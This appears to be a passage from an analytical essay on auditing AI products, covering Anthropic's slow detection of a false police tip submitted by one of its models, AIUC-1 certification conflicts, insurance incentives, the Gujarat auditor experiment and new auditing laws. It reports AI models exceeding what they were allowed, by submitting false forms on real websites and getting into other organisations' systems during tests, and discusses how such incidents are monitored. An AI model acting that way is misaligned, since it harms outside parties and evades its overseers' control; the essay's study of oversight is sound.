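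The full delay was 81 days. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72, then took nine more to tell the police. If it had called the Philadelphia police within an hour of its discovery, they would still have waited more than ten weeks. The two parts of the delay probably had different causes. Quicker notification depends on somebody deciding sooner, which a plan can require and staff can rehearse. To detect such an incident sooner, a company needs monitoring that flags a false form submission as a problem.

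The police didn't notice the tip either until Anthropic told them, and they then found it in the website's records. A company that waits for complaints relies on the injured party to notice the harm, and here the injured party had no reason to look through its spam. The retailer's customers are more likely to complain, but a customer who believes a false 90-day promise won't complain until she is refused a refund, and one wrongly told that she can't return her coat may never complain.

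Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action the company found. Anthropic judges that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. That describes the outcome fairly, but in Philadelphia the website's spam filter did much to limit the impact. An auditor who grades an incident response by the harm done would credit Anthropic for the website's safeguard.

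One case can't show how often companies miss such incidents, or whether Anthropic is slower than its competitors. The public knows about this one because Anthropic looked for it and published what it found. A company that never looked would appear to have fewer incidents. The reports also don't establish whether Anthropic had a written plan for this kind of incident, so it's unclear whether a plan was inadequate, ignored or missing. The tip came from an internal test, where no customer was watching the output.

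A second case suggests that the detection problem wasn't a single lapse. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic found it only after noticing the gap in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

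Checking that a search finds the incidents already known is good practice, and the retailer's auditor could do the same with the chatbot's past failures. With only four known incidents, though, a search that caught just half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and more often if its designers had those four in mind. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, almost three weeks before it discovered the Philadelphia tip. The two are consistent because Anthropic considers the tip far less severe than a break-in. But a company can search nearly half a billion transcripts for one kind of incident and still learn little about other kinds.

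By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had switched off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its security and monitoring "reliably catch behaviours like these" (quoted in The Straits Times). It could test this without waiting for another incident by giving the models a copy of a police website that isn't connected to anything, letting them submit false tips there, and measuring how long its staff take to notice.

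## Can the evidence be trusted when the developer chooses the auditor and the scope?

Anthropic decided what to look for in those 481 million transcripts, and its own model reviewed the ones the first pass flagged. An outside auditor might have looked for something else, but a company usually chooses and pays its outside auditor and has a large say in what the audit covers. This influence can weaken all three kinds of evidence, even when nobody lies.

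### How a company can shape an honest audit

The retailer could weaken each kind of evidence without forging anything. It could give the policy reviewer its incident response plan but withhold the emails in which support staff complained that the plan didn't work. It could show the code inspector the website's chat service but not the phone app. For the red-team test, it could provide a copy of the chatbot on a server with little traffic, where the filter never times out, and rule out attacks hidden in emails and product reviews. In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, attacks hidden in material that the agent read worked almost five times as often as direct ones, so ruling them out might remove most of the failures.

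Any of these restrictions could have an innocent reason. A different team may run the phone app, and few shops want outside testers attacking their live product during the December rush. An auditor can accept a narrow scope and still do honest work, as long as they state in the report what the audit left out. The harm comes when a buyer takes the report as an assessment of the whole product.

Suppose the groundedness filter covers 70,000 of the 100,000 answers that customers receive each week, and the audit covers only those. At the error rates assumed earlier, 0.65% of the filtered answers and 3% of the unfiltered ones are ungrounded. The auditor correctly reports a rate of 0.65%, or about 455 ungrounded answers a week, but misses another 900 among the 30,000 unfiltered answers, which is about two thirds of all the ungrounded answers.

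A company can also choose among results. In the earlier calculation about the refund limit, a faulty limit passed the red-team test 10% of the time, and a pass had a likelihood ratio of 8. Suppose the retailer quietly hires four testing firms and shows buyers only the best result. If the tests are independent, a faulty limit passes at least one of them 34% of the time (1 − 0.9^4), and a working limit almost always does. The ratio falls to about 2.9, even though the buyer reads the same report. Medical researchers register trials before they begin to keep bad results from being hidden. A buyer can get some of the same protection by asking the vendor to state in the contract how many tests it commissioned.

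Most companies won't go to that trouble and will return to the auditor who caused the least delay last year. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary on the White House's recent agreement with AI companies, argues that a credible market also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The pressure is worse for small firms. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, points out that many organisations that assess AI are small enough to depend financially on the companies whose products they evaluate. A firm that gets half its income from one developer has a strong financial reason not to annoy it.

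### Three questions about AIUC-1

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who also teaches at the SANS Institute, raises three structural questions about AIUC's standard in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. They concern the scope, the choice of auditor and AIUC's own incentives.

On scope, he objects that the standard doesn't define an AI agent. Vendors can therefore decide which of their products qualify and which to put forward. They have similar discretion over the tools, data flows and conditions of use. AIUC did propose a definition in its response to the Financial Stability Board, describing an agent as software that pursues an externally set goal and can select and carry out actions with some autonomy. It also proposed that an assessment cover the complete system, including the agent's memory, any other agents it delegates to, and the points where a human must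 approve something.

Writing those definitions into AIUC-1 would fix part of the problem, but the retailer could still certify its chatbot for returns, leave out a second one that negotiates compensation, and put the badge on a page where customers find both. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to be suspicious of a report whose scope is just "the agent".

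The vendor also chooses its auditor from the firms that AIUC has accredited, and those firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser worries that they could become lax, as cheap SOC 2 auditors allegedly did. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so this pressure mainly affects the policy review and the code inspection. Zeltser adds that AIUC accredits auditors on its own authority. Accredited bodies certify companies against ISO 42001, and the AICPA governs SOC 2, but no external body oversees AIUC-1 in the same way. AIUC's partnership with the AICPA may help, though it doesn't by itself make the AICPA responsible for the hostile tests.

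Zeltser considers AIUC's incentives the most consequential of the three. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certification makes possible. Zack Korman, a security researcher whose criticism Zeltser reports, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could lose a customer by setting a stricter requirement, running a harder test or refusing a certificate, and it also loses an insurance sale when a company goes without a certificate.

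Zeltser compares this with credit ratings. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits who pays, but it fits competition less well. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another agency, whereas only AIUC can issue an AIUC-1 certificate. A vendor that fails can't seek an easier version from another issuer, although it can switch to another standard or do without one.

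AIUC may also have a conflict of interest if it helps design the safeguards it tests. In the certification process that Schellman describes, AIUC runs its technical tests after the company has addressed its gaps, and Dattani has described a small customer that needed help building its safeguards. Telling a company what failed and then testing the repair is ordinary auditing, but a tester who recommended a particular filter has a reason to hope that it passes. AIUC could address this by having one team advise and another test, and by recording its advice in each report.

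The auditors face the same temptation. Sensiba tells prospective clients that they will work with their auditor to gather evidence and identify gaps. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. Schellman's rule is safer, but it may mean that a start-up with three employees has to pay two firms instead of one.

### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certifies. At its launch in 2025, the company tied the cost and availability of cover to audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI systems could earn better insurance terms by passing the audit, as drivers do for having airbags. He presented insurance as a middle way between regulation, which is hard to get right,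 and voluntary commitments, which he said companies were already walking back.

The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims, and AIUC appears not to pay most of them. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices, commits the insurer to the cover and earns commission on the premiums. A licensed insurer issues the policies and would pay the claims. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* likewise lists AIUC as a coverholder, a firm that insurers at Lloyd's of London authorise to issue policies on their behalf, and names Beazley as the insurer. AIUC's income may also include a contingent commission, which rises when claims are low.

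As an example with invented figures, suppose AIUC sells policies that bring in $2 million a year in premiums. It keeps 20% of the premiums as commission and receives 15% of any profit the insurer makes on the policies. The insurer has $400,000 in other expenses.

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | $600,000 | $3,000,000 |
| AIUC's fixed commission | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| AIUC's share of the profit | $90,000 | $0 |
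| Insurer's result | $510,000 profit | $1,800,000 loss |

Claims rise by $2.4 million between the two years, but AIUC's income falls by only $90,000, less than 4% of the increase in claims. The real terms could be much less favorable to AIUC. But only the share of the profit rewards AIUC for selling safe policies, because a commission on sales rewards it for selling more policies whether or not they are safe.

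The founders' reply still has some force, because Beazley could raise its prices or end the arrangement after a bad year, leaving AIUC with little insurance to sell. This pressure acts slowly, since a lawsuit over a chatbot's mistake can take years, but the delay also gives Beazley a reason to examine AIUC's tests closely. A buyer should probably give more weight to Beazley's opinion of the tests than to AIUC's.

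The incentive also has gaps that no change to the commission would close. A company can buy the certificate without the insurance, and then its failures lead to no insurance claims. Liability insurance pays out on claims, so it gives nobody a reason to prevent harms that customers never pursue. If the retailer's chatbot wrongly tells 900 people that they can't return a $30 scarf, most of them will keep it and never make a claim.

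In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and warned of "correlated false confidence" when everyone relies on a few auditors or tests. The warning applies to AIUC more than to most, because Kvist has likened AIUC-1 to SOC 2, and a standard that every buyer asks for creates that kind of reliance. If 200 shops pass the same tests and those tests omit questions about warranties, one trick may work on all 200 chatbots. An insurer that had priced them as 200 separate risks would then receive the claims together. AIUC recommends that financial institutions be free to use other frameworks or equivalent methods, provided that the scope, conflicts of interest and testing methods are transparent. A vendor that already has the certificate could sensibly use that freedom to hire a second tester who has never seen AIUC's list of attacks.

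### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

None of this proves that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. The best evidence on this comes from a different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and send the results to the regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

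The researchers placed about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under new rules. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent independent engineers to repeat ("back-check") a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they added a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while back-checks found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Because the researchers had changed only how the auditors worked, the factories must have been responding to the prospect of an honest report.

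Random assignment makes this far stronger evidence than a comparison between strict and lenient auditors, who might have different kinds of client. Its main limit is that the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the main results don't show how much each change contributed. A company that copied only the central payment might see a much smaller benefit.

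The incentives should carry over to AI fairly well, because an AI auditor who wants next year's contract has the same reason to please the client as a pollution auditor does. The back-check carries over less easily. A second engineer can measure the same chimney against the same numerical limit, but a second tester who attacks a chatbot will get different answers, partly by chance, and may disagree with the first about what counts as a failure. For the retailer, the closest equivalent is a second team that grades a random sample of the saved answers and reruns some of the attacks on the same version of the chatbot. That team could repeat the code inspection almost exactly.

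Gujarat's regulator could also compel factories to take part, and it had enough auditors to assign. AIUC-1 is voluntary, and few firms can both read production code and judge a red-team test. Random assignment could send a payments specialist to audit a medical chatbot, so a scheme would have to pick at random from the auditors qualified for each kind of product.

AIUC already accredits the auditors, so it could try much of this without a new law. It could collect the audit fee, pick the auditor and pay for back-checks. Even a few back-checks might deter false reports. If a second firm rechecks one audit in ten and catches a false pass 80% of the time, an auditor who issues ten false passes a year has a 57% chance of being caught at least once. But back-checks organised by AIUC would not address AIUC's own conflicts of interest, so someone else would have to repeat AIUC's technical tests.

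### What the accord and the new laws require

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy the most capable models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

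*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that the White House published in December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will presumably use. An auditor hired before then could help make those standards testable, but would then be judging controls it had helped design.

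The accord lets each company decide who is qualified and what counts as independent. One company could keep the promise by giving its auditor a year of unrestricted access, and another by allowing two weeks of interviews.

State laws go into more detail about who may assess, although they require less of it than the publicity suggests. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't oblige them to use any. Several newer proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private firms that a government licenses to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI has republished, surveys them:

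| Measure | Status | Role of the outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's AI law | Enacted in spring 2026 | In a pilot scheme, the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates help a company in court but don't fully protect it |
| California's SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | Verifiers accredited by the attorney general would have set standards, and companies that met them would have gained a shield from lawsuits |
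| Virginia's study | Under way | A state commission is examining the idea |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Introduced in July 2026 | The largest developers would have to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers |

Under these schemes the developer would typically still select and pay its verifier. A licence keeps out incompetent verifiers, and the state can revoke it if a firm cheats, so it offers more protection than AIUC's accreditation. But the factories in Gujarat also reported to a state regulator, and their auditors were not honest until someone started repeating the measurements.

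If a certificate helps the retailer defeat a customer's lawsuit, the retailer will pay more for one, and a careless audit will harm the customer. Connecticut's partial legal protection is wiser than the full protection California considered, because a court can still examine what happened.

### Four remedies

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, would rely on accreditation and disclosure. In a commentary on the accord, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls for minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, independent reviews of their work, and disclosure of commercial relationships before an audit begins. She also wants reports to state what the audit excluded. Her firm sells these assessments and was the first that AIUC accredited, so it stands to benefit from such rules. They are still good rules, and inexpensive to follow. If the retailer's report had a page headed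 "Not tested" that listed the phone app and Spanish conversations, a buyer could quickly spot both gaps and ask about them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and disclosure works only if somebody reads the report and can act on it. A hospital choosing between vendors can do both, but the retailer's customers will never see the report.

State licensing would protect people who don't read reports, if the state also decided who audits whom. Adding random assignment and back-checks to Connecticut's pilot would be a fairly small change, and five verifiers might be enough to try it. Government assessors could do the audits instead, but they wouldn't necessarily be independent either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the small federal unit that assesses new AI models has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and has staff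 reporting to the White House.

The AI Frontiers essay argues for mandatory liability insurance because a verifier who passes a dangerous product still keeps the fee, while an insurer who does so risks its own capital. AIUC's founders make the same argument for their company, but it is stronger here because the company that judges the risk would also pay the claims. The developer would still choose its insurer, and insurers compete on price, but an insurer that charged too little for a bad product would lose money.

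This could work well for the retailer. Insurers know roughly what a leaked address or an improper refund costs, and both happen often enough to produce data. It would work much less well for the rare disasters that people fear most from the leading developers. An insurer has no past losses to use in pricing an event that has never happened. The damage could also exceed everything the insurer owns, and it would lose nothing more from any damage beyond that point. Insurance would also do little about harms for which nobody makes a claim, such as those to the 900 people with their scarves.

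The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that matter most to people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example of a requirement that seems too narrow to change much of what employers do. Even an auditor assigned at random, paid centrally and checked twice would have calculated only the impact ratios that the law required.

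This seems right, and it means that independence and scope need separate solutions. Someone other than the retailer should have a say in what the auditor tests. Customers' complaints are an easy source of test topics. If a fifth of them concern warranties, the auditor should test questions about warranties whether or not the retailer has listed them. Even an honest, independent auditor will report wrong results if its grading model is bad. CDT's companion survey, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that outside assessors may reduce conflicts of interest, but that it remains very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to.

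These remedies can be combined, but no one has tested any of them on AI audits as Duflo and her colleagues tested theirs on pollution audits. If a government could make only one change, the evidence from Gujarat favours having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor, and repeating a sample of the auditor's work. A single buyer can insist on disclosure immediately.

### The case for internal audit

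Outside auditors are present only during their visits, but an internal audit team works at the company all year. Its members are employees who check the company's own controls and have no part in building or running them. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that developers of advanced AI should have such a team. It would continually assess how the company manages risk, report directly to the board of directors, and be organisationally independent of senior management. The board would then get a more accurate picture of the risks than the executives alone might give it.

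Internal auditors have less need to bargain over scope or access. The retailer's own auditor could notice during routine work that the Spanish exemption had appeared, and could read the emails about the incident response plan that an outside reviewer never received. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones. It also noted that pressure to publish them could discourage rigorous self-examination, since people write more frankly when they don't expect an audience. But it concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently.

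*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out three ways to staff an internal audit team: employees only, an internal head of audit with outside specialists, or an outside firm for everything. The mixed arrangement probably suits the retailer best, because one employee would know where everything is and hired testers would run the attacks. Outsourcing everything would bring back the problem of who picks the firm.

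AIUC recommends several layers of assessment for high-risk products. The team that runs the product first shows that its controls work, a separate function challenges that conclusion, and internal audit assesses both. A company would add outside assessors where its own staff lack the independence, skill or access. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work, to be used "where appropriate". Developers would like to decide when it is appropriate, but the accord's signatories have at least given up that choice by promising both an internal team and an external auditor.

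Internal auditors depend on the developer even more than outside auditors do, because they could lose their jobs, whereas an outside auditor risks only a client. Fear of losing a job can also weaken an outside audit, because outside auditors rely on employees to tell them what to ask for, and employees who are afraid will tell them less.

A company can reduce that fear by stating in writing what staff may share with an evaluator, and by requiring approval from the board's independent committee before dismissing anyone whose job is to check the company's safeguards.
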